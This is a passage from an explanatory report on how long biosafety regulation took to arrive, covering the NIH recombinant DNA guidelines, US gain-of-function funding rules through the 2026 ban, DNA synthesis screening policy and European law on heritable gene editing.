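The NIH began to loosen the guidelines in December 1978. In January 1980 it lowered the physical containment required for many experiments with K-12, the strain that scientists used in about four-fifths of recombinant DNA studies, and in July 1981 it exempted K-12 work almost entirely. In April 1981 David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, and Allan Campbell had proposed going further by making the guidelines a voluntary code without penalties. In February 1982 the advisory committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that kept the rules mandatory for institutions that received NIH money.

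The Asilomar statement recommended more protection at the start and changes to the rules as evidence came in. Specialists meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 concluded that K-12 was very unlikely to turn into a dangerous gut microbe. By the end of 1978, nobody had reported harm from a recombinant DNA experiment.

Some of the reassuring evidence was already available in 1975. Anderson had presented his results at Asilomar, and one working group's report included similar calculations, but Fredrickson says the debate moved too fast for people to absorb them. When Anderson asked that group's members which of them had handled microbes capable of causing epidemics, they admitted they had very little experience. If more infection specialists had taken part, the rules might have been milder from the beginning.

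The clean safety record under the first guidelines is weak evidence that they were unnecessary, because laboratories were doing the experiments under containment. The years after 1981 are a better test, because most work with K-12 then went ahead with few special precautions. The National Library of Medicine reports no accidental new epidemic pathogen in three decades of recombinant DNA research. The early rules were probably too strict for K-12, but the NIH started to relax them after two and a half years, far sooner than Congress revised its ban on cancer-causing food additives. On balance, the NIH seems to have learned from experience more than it overreacted, which supports Fredrickson's preference for rules that an agency could revise.

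### What Asilomar left out

The organisers kept biological warfare and gene therapy off the agenda. Only one bioethicist attended, according to Sundaram, who also quotes the historian Charles Weiner's complaint that scientists had defined the issue as a technical problem needing "a technical fix". Robert Sinsheimer, a biologist who attended, said the same year that the meeting had given no explicit thought to the wider social and ethical implications, including the eventual genetic engineering of humans (quoted in Inf'OGM, 2025). An activist group, Science for the People, sent the conference an open letter saying that molecular biologists could not regulate the work wisely on their own. The group wanted the pause to continue until the public had a say, but the participants never formally discussed the letter.

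Berg later replied that the uses his critics had in mind were still far off and that a short meeting had to deal with the immediate question. This is a fair answer on gene therapy, because a meeting that also had to settle the ethics of altering humans would probably not have agreed on laboratory safety in three and a half days.

Defenders of the rules can point out that the Biological Weapons Convention already covered weapons. The NIH's advisory committee relied on the convention in June 1982, when it declined to add a ban on using recombinant DNA to develop biological weapons. The convention offered less protection than this suggested, because the Soviet Union was secretly violating it, but a condition on American grants would not have stopped the Soviet programme either.

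The defence is weakest against the charge that the public was excluded. People outside the field were exposed to any risk and paid for much of the research, but many of them took part only after the scientists had written the first draft of the rules. Cambridge residents proved able to judge the technical arguments, and their ordinance did not drive the work away. The city became a centre of the biotechnology industry. By the end of 1978 the NIH had added 14 members to its advisory committee, six of whom were not biologists.

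The fiftieth-anniversary meeting, held at Asilomar in February 2025, drew a broader group than the 1975 meeting. According to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, 300 people came from six continents. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* explains that participants wrote separate statements called "entreaties", and that the organisers accepted any that at least 10 per cent of attendees endorsed. The 1975 meeting had adopted a single set of recommendations. The entreaties covered subjects including the use of artificial intelligence in biology and mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of life's normal molecules. They are not binding, and because the threshold was so low, an entreaty does not show what the whole meeting thought.

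The broader guest list did not satisfy every critic. GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) reported on an open statement that disputed the democratic legitimacy of any proposals from the meeting.

### The dates on the common clocks

| Clock | Event | Years from October 1972 |
|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | Jackson, Symons and Berg's paper, October 1972 | 0 |
| First warning | Singer and Söll's letter in *Science*, 21 September 1973 | 0.9 |
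| First restraint | Berg committee's call for a pause, 18 July 1974 | 1.8 |
| First binding rule | NIH guidelines, for NIH laboratories, grantees and contractors, 23 June 1976 | 3.7 |
| First local law | Cambridge ordinance, February 1977 | 4.3 |
| First national rule covering private laboratories | British workplace safety regulations, 1 August 1978 | 5.8 |
| Full regime, European Community | Deadline for national laws under the 1990 directives, 23 October 1991 | 19.0 |
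| Full regime, United States | None | About 54, still open |

Pollack's objection in 1971 does not count as the first warning because he made it privately. The starting date is also debatable, because the 1972 molecule never entered a cell and people feared living bacteria that could multiply and spread. Counting from Cohen and Boyer's paper of November 1973 would shorten the lag before the NIH guidelines to 2.6 years. It would also put the first warning two months before the demonstration, because Boyer had described the result at the Gordon Conference before publishing it.

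## Why did rules on gain-of-function research take so long to settle?

Between March 2012 and July 2026, the American government issued at least seven measures on gain-of-function research. It first halted funding about three years after the experiments that started the dispute, a slightly shorter lag than for the NIH's recombinant DNA guidelines. But that halt was temporary, and a standing ban on funding the most dangerous work took almost 15 years.

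The rules took so long partly because "gain-of-function", taken literally, also covers harmless work, such as making bacteria that produce insulin. Officials wanted a name for the few experiments that might create a pandemic germ. In 2016 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a federal advisory committee, proposed "gain-of-function research of concern" for work that could produce a pathogen that both spreads easily and causes severe disease. *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, uses the same term for any research that changes a microbe's traits in ways that could raise the risk of illness or death in people. The same experiment can therefore be gain-of-function research of concern in one official document but not in another.

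### Bird flu in ferrets

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his team had produced a form of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison got a similar result with a hybrid flu virus. The NIH had paid for both projects. H5N1 had killed about 60 per cent of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Ferrets catch flu much as people do, so the experiments suggested that H5N1 could start to spread easily between people, though results in ferrets may not hold for humans.

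Scientists had warned about such work for a decade. In 2001 Australian researchers trying to develop a contraceptive for mice reported that they had accidentally made mousepox deadly even to many vaccinated animals, and warned that someone might do something similar with a human virus. In 2004 a National Research Council committee, chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink, listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved review before they began. The government responded by creating the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), but did not require these reviews.

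The NSABB first examined the H5N1 work only after the papers had been submitted to journals. In December 2011 it asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. Three months later, after seeing revised manuscripts, it recommended publishing both in full, although six members voted against publishing Fouchier's.

In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in this kind of research, but it lasted about a year. Paul Berg's pause in 1974 had led to Asilomar and a common set of safety rules. The flu researchers never agreed on an equivalent and resumed work under whatever conditions their own governments set.

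### Seven measures in fourteen years

| Measure | What prompted it | Whom it bound | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-use policy, March 2012 | The H5N1 papers | Federal agencies, which had to review their projects on 15 listed microbes and toxins | The 2024 policy absorbed it |
| Institutional dual-use policy, September 2014 | Planned follow-up to the 2012 policy | Institutions with federal life-science funding, from September 2015 | The 2024 policy absorbed it |
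| Funding pause, October 2014 | The H5N1 dispute and accidents at government laboratories | Applicants for new federal money for certain work on flu, SARS and MERS viruses | Ended in December 2017 |
| Review framework, 2017 | The review of risks and benefits held during the pause | Applicants to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) | The 2024 policy absorbed it |
| Combined policy, May 2024 | COVID-19 and criticism of the 2017 framework | Institutions with federal life-science funding, from May 2025 | The White House ordered its replacement |
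| Executive Order 14292, May 2025 | A new administration that blamed COVID-19 on a laboratory | Federal agencies and the researchers they fund | Its funding suspension continues |
| Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research, July 2026 | The executive order | Federal agencies, and researchers and institutions with federal life-science funding | Awaiting agency guidance |

"Dual-use" research is legitimate work that someone could misuse to cause harm. The 2012 US policy on such research listed seven worrying effects an experiment might have, but it covered only work with 15 microbes and toxins. Those 15 did not include the coronavirus that caused the SARS outbreak of 2003.

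The 2014 pause followed a summer in which scientists at federal laboratories may have exposed colleagues to live anthrax and others found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room. The pause stopped new grants but was voluntary for researchers who already had funding. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), the NIH sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about projects it thought the pause covered.

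The 2017 framework let this research resume if a panel at HHS reviewed it first. No other department set up such a process. The NIH, which wanted to fund the projects, also decided which ones to refer to the panel. Reason (2025) reports that the panel saw only a handful and let almost all of them proceed unchanged. In 2023 GAO recommended that HHS define its terms so that reviewers would apply them consistently, but HHS had not done so by December 2025.

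The 2024 policy brought far more microbes and experiments under review. COGR, an association of research institutions, complained of the burden on scientists and their reviewers. Reason, by contrast, criticises the policy because it would still have let funding agencies choose which projects faced the toughest scrutiny. In January 2025, a Trump administration memorandum told agencies to consider postponing rules not yet in effect. Reason reports that the administration suspended the policy, which seems overstated, since the Congressional Research Service still described the matter as undecided in March.

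President Trump signed the executive order on 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect. It gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace that policy, and suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime. The NIH told its grantees in June how it would apply the order. Its definition, quoted in the University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025), covers research that could cause disease by making an infectious agent or toxin more harmful or more transmissible. The science office missed its September deadline by more than ten months.

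### What the 2026 policy prohibits

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) carries the date 20 July, and officials released it on 28 July. It lists seven outcomes:

- making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms
- disrupting useful immunity to it, or making a vaccine less effective
- making it resistant to treatment or harder to detect
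- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
- changing which species or tissues it can infect
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

An experiment counts as dangerous only if it also "could result in significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals or serious damage to farming. Federal agencies may not fund an experiment that meets this test and seeks, achieves or carries a substantial risk of one of the seven outcomes. If the experiment only has the potential to produce such an outcome, an agency may fund it after a review. "Potential" means experts would expect the outcome with a non-trivial likelihood, so scientists and their reviewers have to distinguish a substantial risk from a merely non-trivial one.

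Before applying for funding, the scientist makes a first judgement in writing about whether the project might qualify. If it might, the scientist and a review committee at the institution weigh its risks and benefits and plan how to keep it from becoming prohibited research. A single federal panel, the "independent third-party review body", then has about 90 days to make a recommendation, or 30 in an emergency or for urgent national security work. Each year, the panel can also audit up to a quarter of the cases in which scientists declared that their work raised no concern.

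The panel is less independent than its name implies. The funding agencies set it up, its members include government officials, and the agency makes the final decision. But its members must have no conflicts of interest, and it is separate from the NIH, which is an improvement on the 2017 arrangement. Two bills introduced in Congress in March 2025 would go further by giving an independent board the power to approve or refuse funding.

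A scientist whose project unexpectedly looks like prohibited research must stop and report it within 24 hours. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose their current grants and be barred from federal life-science funding for up to five years. The law firm Butler Snow writes on Mondaq that a false certification could also expose an institution to a lawsuit under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses.

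These penalties are severe, but they depend on federal money. An institution with federal life-science grants must report dangerous experiments that it pays for from other sources, but the policy does not forbid them. A company with no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures, though not doing so may count against it if it later applies for funding. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific estimated that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector. Ending all such research would take further legislation, according to the policy. The policy also does not restrict purely computational work unless a country or institution "of concern" is involved. Because it is an executive policy, a later president could withdraw it without asking Congress.

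The list of outcomes is nearly the same as in the 2012 policy, but the government now applies it to any biological agent instead of only 15, and an outcome that once led to a review can now rule out funding. *A theory of international technology regulation* describes the same pattern in international rules, which become more binding while their content changes little.

Agencies had 120 days to issue guidance, until 17 November 2026, although another passage in the policy allows them 180. The 24 November version of a Harvard Medical School list of regulatory changes still had the policy on its watchlist and showed no NIH guidance. It also didn't mention the review panel, which was due by 18 October. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) explains that projects officials have flagged stay paused until both the guidance and the panel exist. The delay holds up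 the researchers on these projects, including those whose work the panel might eventually allow.

### Why experts could not settle it

The scientists at Asilomar also disagreed about risk, but they could compromise by matching precautions to the danger. This was harder with the H5N1 experiments. The researchers already worked in high-containment laboratories, and their critics thought an escape, however unlikely, could kill so many people that nobody should do the work.

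Scientists disagreed widely about how likely gain-of-function research was to start a pandemic. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the physician Thomas Inglesby estimated that each year of such research in one laboratory carried between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting one. Fouchier, taking account of the safeguards in his own laboratory, estimated a chance more than a million times lower. Better records would narrow the gap, but the United States has no single register of laboratory accidents, and institutions do not have to report all of them to the government.

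The benefits are also uncertain. Supporters argue that knowing which mutations help a virus spread lets health officials watch for them in nature and choose which vaccines to stockpile. Critics reply that safer research, such as developing vaccines that work against many strains, could achieve as much. GAO found that the experiments had advanced knowledge of how pathogens infect people and spread, but found no broad agreement on how far they had led directly to vaccines or treatments. Its evidence was thin, since seven of the 11 publications it used from its literature search were commentaries and it interviewed eight experts. Still, 15 years after the ferret experiments, one might expect supporters to point to a clearer medical success.

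The lack of an agreed definition explains less of the delay than it seems to, because the government stopped funding in 2014 without one and the 2026 ban still relies on disputed wording. Vague terms mainly weakened the rules between those dates by letting the NIH decide that a project fell outside them. The NIH had acted quickly on recombinant DNA when leading scientists asked it to. But it had already funded the disputed gain-of-function research, and many leading virologists wanted that work to continue.

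### The effect of COVID-19

The pandemic turned a specialist argument into a political one. In 2014 the NIH had given EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit, a grant to study bat coronaviruses, partly at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Scientists combined parts of different bat viruses and found that the combined viruses could infect human cells. Some critics said the funding pause should have covered this work. Defenders of the work replied that the original virus could infect human cells too, so the scientists had not enhanced it. The NIH reportedly concluded that neither the pause nor the 2017 framework applied.

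An informal NIH committee advised on such decisions during the pause, according to emails released to an advocacy group and described in U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*. Some of the hybrid viruses later proved more harmful in mice that carried human genes. That result is a good reason not to let the agency that funds the work define gain-of-function research, though it does not show that the experiments caused the pandemic.

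Many politicians treated rules on gain-of-function research as part of the argument over who was to blame for COVID-19, which made it harder to discuss the rules separately. Nobody has settled where the virus came from. In December 2024 the Republican majority on a House subcommittee concluded that it probably emerged from a research-related accident, while the Democratic minority said that a natural origin and a laboratory accident both remained plausible. The case for stricter rules does not depend on the answer, since a laboratory could cause a pandemic even if this one began in an animal market.

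COVID-19 is probably why the White House eventually chose a ban, but the response was slow. The 2024 policy came more than four years after the outbreak began, and the executive order came only after a change of president.

### Virologists' objections

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) said that the 2026 policy would weaken the country's ability to deal with infectious disease. According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal, an ASM officer, argued for investing in safe laboratories and training instead. ASM also objected that the policy combined broad definitions with high penalties, and that the line between prohibited and reviewable research was unclear. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, told *Science* that she thought the policy was meant to "put a chill on all kinds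 of research" into infectious disease.

Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who writes for the campaign group Biosafety Now, answers that the NIH has no reason to discourage research it exists to fund. He adds that the Fink committee had already listed most of the categories in 2004. He also welcomes the case-by-case review of borderline projects, because no list can cover every dangerous experiment.

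His point about the Fink committee shows that scientists have had time to get used to the categories, but it doesn't answer the complaint about breadth. The committee wanted experts to review such experiments, whereas the government now refuses to fund some of them. Laboratories also routinely adapt human viruses to infect mice, which changes which species the viruses can infect. The requirement of serious harm to society should exclude most of that work, but a cautious university may not want to risk five years of funding on that interpretation. According to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), even some scientists who favour tighter rules fear that the vague wording could cause confusion. Their criticism is harder to dismiss as self-interest. Clear guidance with worked examples could address much of it.

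### Rules in other countries

Few other governments have written rules specifically for gain-of-function experiments. European Union and British laws on genetically modified organisms cover private as well as public laboratories, but they deal mainly with whether a laboratory can contain a modified microbe, not whether anyone should create it. In 2012 the Dutch government made Fouchier obtain an export licence before he published his paper. He challenged the requirement in court and lost in 2013. An appeal court set that judgment aside in 2015 without deciding whether the government could require a licence.

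China's biosecurity law, in force since April 2021, requires approval or registration for higher-risk biotechnology research. The World Health Organization issued nonbinding guidance on dual-use research in 2022. The United States called on other countries to help end dangerous gain-of-function research when it released its 2026 policy. Wain-Hobson complains that Europeans have hardly discussed the subject.

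### The dates on the common clocks

| Clock | Event | Years from September 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| First warning | Mousepox paper, February 2001 | −10.6 |
| First demonstration | Fouchier's announcement, September 2011 | 0 |
| First restraint | Flu researchers' voluntary pause, 20 January 2012 | 0.4 |
| First binding rule | Pause in new federal funding, 17 October 2014 | 3.1 |
| Review before funding | HHS framework, December 2017 | 6.3 |
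| Second funding suspension | Executive Order 14292, 5 May 2025 | 13.6 |
| Funding ban | US policy of 20 July 2026 | 14.9 |
| Full regime | None | Over 15, still open |

The H5N1 work is a better starting point than the mousepox paper because it involved a virus that already killed people. The mousepox paper could also count as the first demonstration, since it showed that scientists could make a virus deadlier, and starting there would add 10.6 years to every later figure. Before 2011, American law already restricted who could possess certain dangerous microbes, including highly pathogenic bird flu, and those restrictions also apply to private laboratories. The 3.1-year lag therefore runs to the first rule aimed at gain-of-function experiments themselves, which covered only new federal funding.

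## Why is DNA synthesis screening still not required of everyone?

No federal law in the United States requires every company that sells made-to-order DNA to check what a sequence could do or who is buying it. The first American screening rule with a penalty took effect in April 2025, 22.8 years after scientists announced they had built a live virus from mail-order DNA. It applied only to buyers who take federal research money. Some suppliers were screening orders voluntarily in the 2000s, and many now want a law requiring their competitors to do the same.

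To order DNA, a customer sends a supplier a sequence of letters, each standing for one of the four nucleotides that make up DNA. The supplier builds the molecule chemically, one nucleotide at a time, and posts it. Many orders are for oligonucleotides, short single strands with many routine laboratory uses, but some suppliers also assemble whole genes. A benchtop synthesiser does the chemistry in the customer's own laboratory, so there is no order for an outside company to inspect.

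Suppliers screen an order by using software to compare the sequence with databases of pathogens and toxins. If the software finds a "sequence of concern", a stretch of DNA linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin, a specialist decides whether to fill the order, ask more questions or refuse. Many matches turn out to be harmless, and paying specialists to review matches makes screening expensive. Suppliers screen a customer by confirming the buyer's identity, looking for warning signs and, if the order contains a sequence of concern, checking that the buyer has a legitimate use for it.

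### From poliovirus to an industry protocol

In July 2002 Jeronimo Cello, Aniko Paul and Eckard Wimmer, of the State University of New York at Stony Brook, reported making poliovirus from synthetic DNA. They needed only the virus's published sequence and short DNA strands that companies sold. The virus they made killed human cells in culture and paralysed or killed mice. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, consider the result unsurprising because David Baltimore and Vincent Racaniello had already made an infectious DNA copy of the virus in 1981. But that copy was made from the RNA of real poliovirus. Wimmer told the *New York Times* that he meant the 2002 work as a warning that terrorists could make biological weapons "without needing the real thing".

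In December 2004, Congress made it a crime to make or acquire smallpox virus without authorisation, with a minimum sentence of 25 years. The law did not require suppliers to screen orders, but it defined the virus so broadly that it arguably covered the strain used as a vaccine, and suppliers worried that they could commit a serious crime by filling an ordinary order.

In June 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* used an invented company name to buy a 78-letter piece of the roughly 185,000-letter smallpox genome and had it sent to a house in London. The piece was harmless, and he had asked scientists to help him choose it. But his article showed that many suppliers screened orders only sometimes or not at all.

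Seven companies formed a consortium that summer to agree on common practices, and worked with the FBI on a way to report suspicious orders. The consortium relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive. In 2009 two of the largest suppliers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed replacing human review with an automatic check against a fixed list of sequences. This would have been faster and cheaper but less thorough, and they withdrew the idea within months after others in the field criticized it.

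A trade group founded by five German suppliers completed a code of conduct on 3 November 2009 that kept human experts in the screening process. On 19 November, GeneArt, DNA2.0 and three other companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) and announced a very similar protocol. Members agreed to screen every gene order and customer, keep records for eight years and refuse orders they could not justify, but companies that did not join had no such obligation.

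### Thirteen years of guidance

The government could have imposed a funding condition much earlier. In December 2006 the NSABB, the federal committee that later reviewed the bird flu papers, recommended requiring suppliers to meet common standards and requiring federally funded scientists to buy only from companies that met them. An interagency group took up the report in June 2007 and chose voluntary guidance, reasoning that guidance would be easier to update than a law and would not require a new regulator.

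The federal health department, HHS, published the guidance in October 2010. HHS asked suppliers of double-stranded DNA to check customers and to look for stretches of 200 letters or more that matched a regulated pathogen or toxin more closely than anything else. HHS left out oligonucleotides because they were harder to turn into a dangerous agent and would have been harder for their makers to screen.

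In January 2018 Canadian scientists published a method for making horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA. Many experts had thought the virus was too large to make this way. The White House started a review of the guidance that year, but the review lapsed until HHS restarted it in August 2020. The new version, released in October 2023, covered RNA as well as DNA, lowered the threshold to 50 letters and included dangerous sequences from organisms that no law regulates. It also asked makers of benchtop machines to build screening into them. Companies still faced no penalty for ignoring the guidance.

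### Which was the first binding rule?

The guidance became a funding condition through an executive order on artificial intelligence. President Biden signed the order in October 2023, partly out of concern that AI would help people misuse synthetic DNA. The White House science office issued a framework in April 2024, and from 26 April 2025 scientists could spend federal life-science money on synthetic DNA and benchtop machines only if the seller followed the framework. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, suppliers had to screen for 200-letter matches at first, and the 50-letter threshold would apply from 13 October 2026.

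Nine days after the framework took effect, President Trump's Executive Order 14292 told the science office to revise or replace it within 90 days. Experts disagree about whether the framework stayed in force in the meantime. Epstein and colleagues write that the order rescinded it, while *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* treats it as in place until the government revised it. The HHS preparedness office said only that agencies would "revise or replace" it, on its page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. In *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (2026), the lawyer Ashwin Ram still expected the stricter stage to begin on 13 October 2026, though the promised instructions had not appeared.

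An order to revise or replace a rule does not cancel it at once, so the framework probably stayed in force after the order to replace it. Even if that order did cancel it immediately, the framework had been a condition of federal funding for nine days, which makes it the first binding rule on screening, although a weak one. Suppliers certified their own compliance, and when Trump withdrew Biden's order in January 2025, federal agencies had not produced the technical standards and tests that Biden's order called for. If a rule counts only when officials can verify compliance, the first would be the framework's 2026 replacement, and the lag would be a year and a half longer.

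### What the November 2026 policy requires

The White House issued the replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (also called NSTM-6), on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline. It takes effect in phases and should be in full force in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes its main requirements:

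- Anyone who receives federal life-science funding, directly or through another institution, must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from certified "Adherent Suppliers".
- To qualify, a supplier must verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. It must also send orders of 50 or more nucleotides through a screening system verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency.
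- NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern and test both screening systems and suppliers by trying to get past them.
- A new benchtop machine must refuse any job that a verified screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.
- Violators can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years. One scientist's violation can count against the whole institution.

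The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier with no federally funded customers can ignore it, and NTI writes that nothing requires a supplier with both federally funded and private customers to screen the private ones. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* cites estimates that about three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA have federal funding, though there are no official figures. If they are roughly right, most suppliers will want certification, and it may be simpler for them to screen everybody. But high average coverage is less reassuring than it sounds, because a person planning an attack would look for a supplier that doesn't screen.

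Supporters of screening see other weaknesses. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, quotes three of them. Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubts that NIST will get enough money for the work. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology objects that pieces shorter than 50 nucleotides escape screening. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, points out that the rules for benchtop machines apply only to new ones. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back or exchange old machines.

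Screening may be hardest to enforce on benchtop machines. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026), Monrad and colleagues, who fund biosecurity projects at Sentinel Bio, call the policy a big step. But they say that, as far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing these machines.

### Proposals to cover every supplier

Two bills before Congress would apply more widely than a funding condition can. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, in January 2026. It would require every company that sells synthetic DNA or benchtop machines in the United States to screen orders and verify the customers who order sequences of concern, under rules from the Department of Commerce. The House has its own bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197. Neither had become law by 12 November, when NTI urged the sponsors to merge them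 and aim to pass the merged bill early in the next Congress, which starts in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

California has had a law on DNA synthesis screening since August 2022, but it only requires the California State University system to write purchasing guidance and asks the University of California to do the same. It does not regulate suppliers. Assembly Bill 1864, introduced in February 2026, would require screening within the state, but it is unclear whether it became law. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) still listed it as a bill in October, after the legislative session had ended, but much of the article's text was written months earlier.

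The European Commission proposed the broadest measure, the EU Biotech Act, in December 2025. It would require all businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA in the European Union to carry out screening, and would also cover benchtop machines. National authorities would audit suppliers and could fine them up to 5 per cent of their worldwide annual revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the act to be adopted in 2027. New Zealand's Gene Technology Bill would also make screening compulsory, but it has stalled over its rules on genetically modified organisms. Britain published guidance in October 2024 that resembles the American guidance of 2023 and is also voluntary.

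China has no national screening guidance, though BGI and other large Chinese suppliers have joined the IGSC. Mehta and Hopkins think American rules could still spread abroad, because American customers buy 30 to 40 per cent of the world's synthetic DNA and foreign companies want to sell to them. That should work for exporters, but a company that sells only to laboratories in its own country would have no reason to change.

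### Why did a rule that suppliers wanted take so long?

Careful suppliers have a commercial reason to want a law requiring screening. Writing as a supplier in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack says that screening costs money, delays orders and sometimes means turning customers away, while a competitor that skips it may win the sale. The burden has grown because the price of DNA has fallen much faster than the cost of having experts review matches.

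Industry support for legislation is recent. The companies that organised in 2006 wanted sensible rules, but they also wanted to prevent more laws like the one on smallpox. In 2021 a Maryland bill would have required suppliers to obtain certification, with fines of up to $1,000 a day for operating without it. The state's technology industry association opposed it, arguing that the matter needed federal regulation rather than differing state laws, and the bill was withdrawn. Major suppliers such as Twist have since endorsed federal bills.

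No agency had clear authority over the whole industry either. The health and agriculture departments controlled who could hold certain dangerous microbes and some of their genomes, and the Department of Commerce controlled exports, but nobody regulated ordinary domestic sales of DNA. This helps explain why there is still no general rule for suppliers, but not why the funding condition took until 2025, since agencies could have added one to their grants without asking Congress, as the NIH did for recombinant DNA in 1976. A 2015 study from the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genetics research centre, noted that such a condition would give suppliers a strong incentive to comply.

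The better explanation for that delay is that officials saw little urgency. Nobody is known to have used mail-order DNA in an attack, and the 2015 study found that voluntary compliance was widespread. Experts also disagreed about the danger. Gronvall welcomed the 2010 guidance and advised against anything stricter, and other researchers argued that making a virus took practical skills that a novice could not get from a sequence. Dangerous sequences were also hard to define in law beyond a list of known pathogens, because scientists could not yet predict from a sequence alone whether an organism would cause disease, as a National Academies report concluded in 2010.

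AI weakened the case for waiting to make screening compulsory. The 2023 order that led to the funding condition was about AI, and in June 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies signed an open letter asking Congress to require screening. According to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*, they fear that AI will make it easier to get the knowledge that most people have lacked to make biological weapons. Outside tests of suppliers have also found gaps in voluntary screening, though the IGSC disputes how much one prominent test proved.

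### The dates on the common clocks

| Clock | Event | Years from July 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | Synthetic poliovirus, 11 July 2002 | 0 |
| First warning | Wimmer's comments to the *New York Times*, July 2002 | 0 |
| Criminal ban on making smallpox virus | US law of 17 December 2004 | 2.4 |
| First restraint | German-led trade group's code of conduct, 3 November 2009 | 7.3 |
| First government guidance | HHS guidance, 12 October 2010 | 8.3 |
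| First binding rule on screening | 2024 framework in effect for federally funded buyers, 26 April 2025 | 22.8 |
| Replacement with verified screening | NSTM-6 issued, 5 November 2026 | 24.3 |
| Full regime | None | Over 24, still open |

The smallpox law is binding, and ending the count there would shorten the lag to 2.4 years. But it covers only one virus, and a supplier can obey it without screening for anything else. Neither the United States nor the European Union has a law in force that requires all suppliers to screen, so the lag before a full regime is at least 24 years and still growing.

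## Did existing law already cover CRISPR gene editing?

Existing law in much of Europe did cover CRISPR, at least for the use that worried people most. A treaty in force since December 1999 barred its members from creating children with edited, inheritable DNA. Scientists showed they could aim CRISPR at a chosen piece of DNA more than 12 years later. European law on modified crops also predated CRISPR, but many plant breeders thought it covered plants that should have been exempt, and the European Union (EU) took almost eight years to agree on a replacement.

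CRISPR gene editing is adapted from a defence that bacteria use against viruses. In a paper published online in *Science* on 28 June 2012, Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and colleagues showed that they could aim the bacterial cutting enzyme, Cas9, at a chosen piece of DNA by changing the enzyme's RNA guide. When a living cell repairs such a cut, it often disables the gene or copies in a sequence the scientist has supplied. Older editing tools could also make targeted cuts, but *Mitigating Risks from Gene Editing and Synthetic Biology* (Patrick and Barton, 2024) describes them as difficult and slow to use.

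Three uses of CRISPR have separate legal histories: editing human embryos, eggs or sperm, which makes changes that any resulting child could pass on; editing crops; and creating gene drives, which spread a gene through a wild population, such as mosquitoes. Treatments that edit only a patient's body cells fall under ordinary medical regulation.

### The treaty on heritable changes

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the Oviedo Convention for signature on 4 April 1997. Article 13 allows changes to the human genome only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and only if the aim is not to change the genome of any descendants. Thirty states have ratified it, according to *Heritable genome editing in human beings* (Schennach, 2023), a report for the organisation's parliamentary assembly. Germany and Britain have not, but both prohibit heritable editing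 under national law, as the Center for Genetics and Society, a campaign group, notes in *European Convention Continues to Ban Germline Editing*. Germany's ban dates from January 1991.

Article 13 depends on the aim of the procedure, so a doctor might argue that the aim was to spare one child a disease and that the effect on later generations was incidental. *Human germline editing is not prohibited by the Oviedo Convention* (Beriain, Armaza and Sánchez, 2019) disputes the usual reading. In 2022 the committee responsible for the convention rejected any such loophole. It left the wording alone but stated that nobody may use edited embryos, eggs or sperm for procreation (Council of Europe, *Conclusions of the re-examination process of Article 13*).

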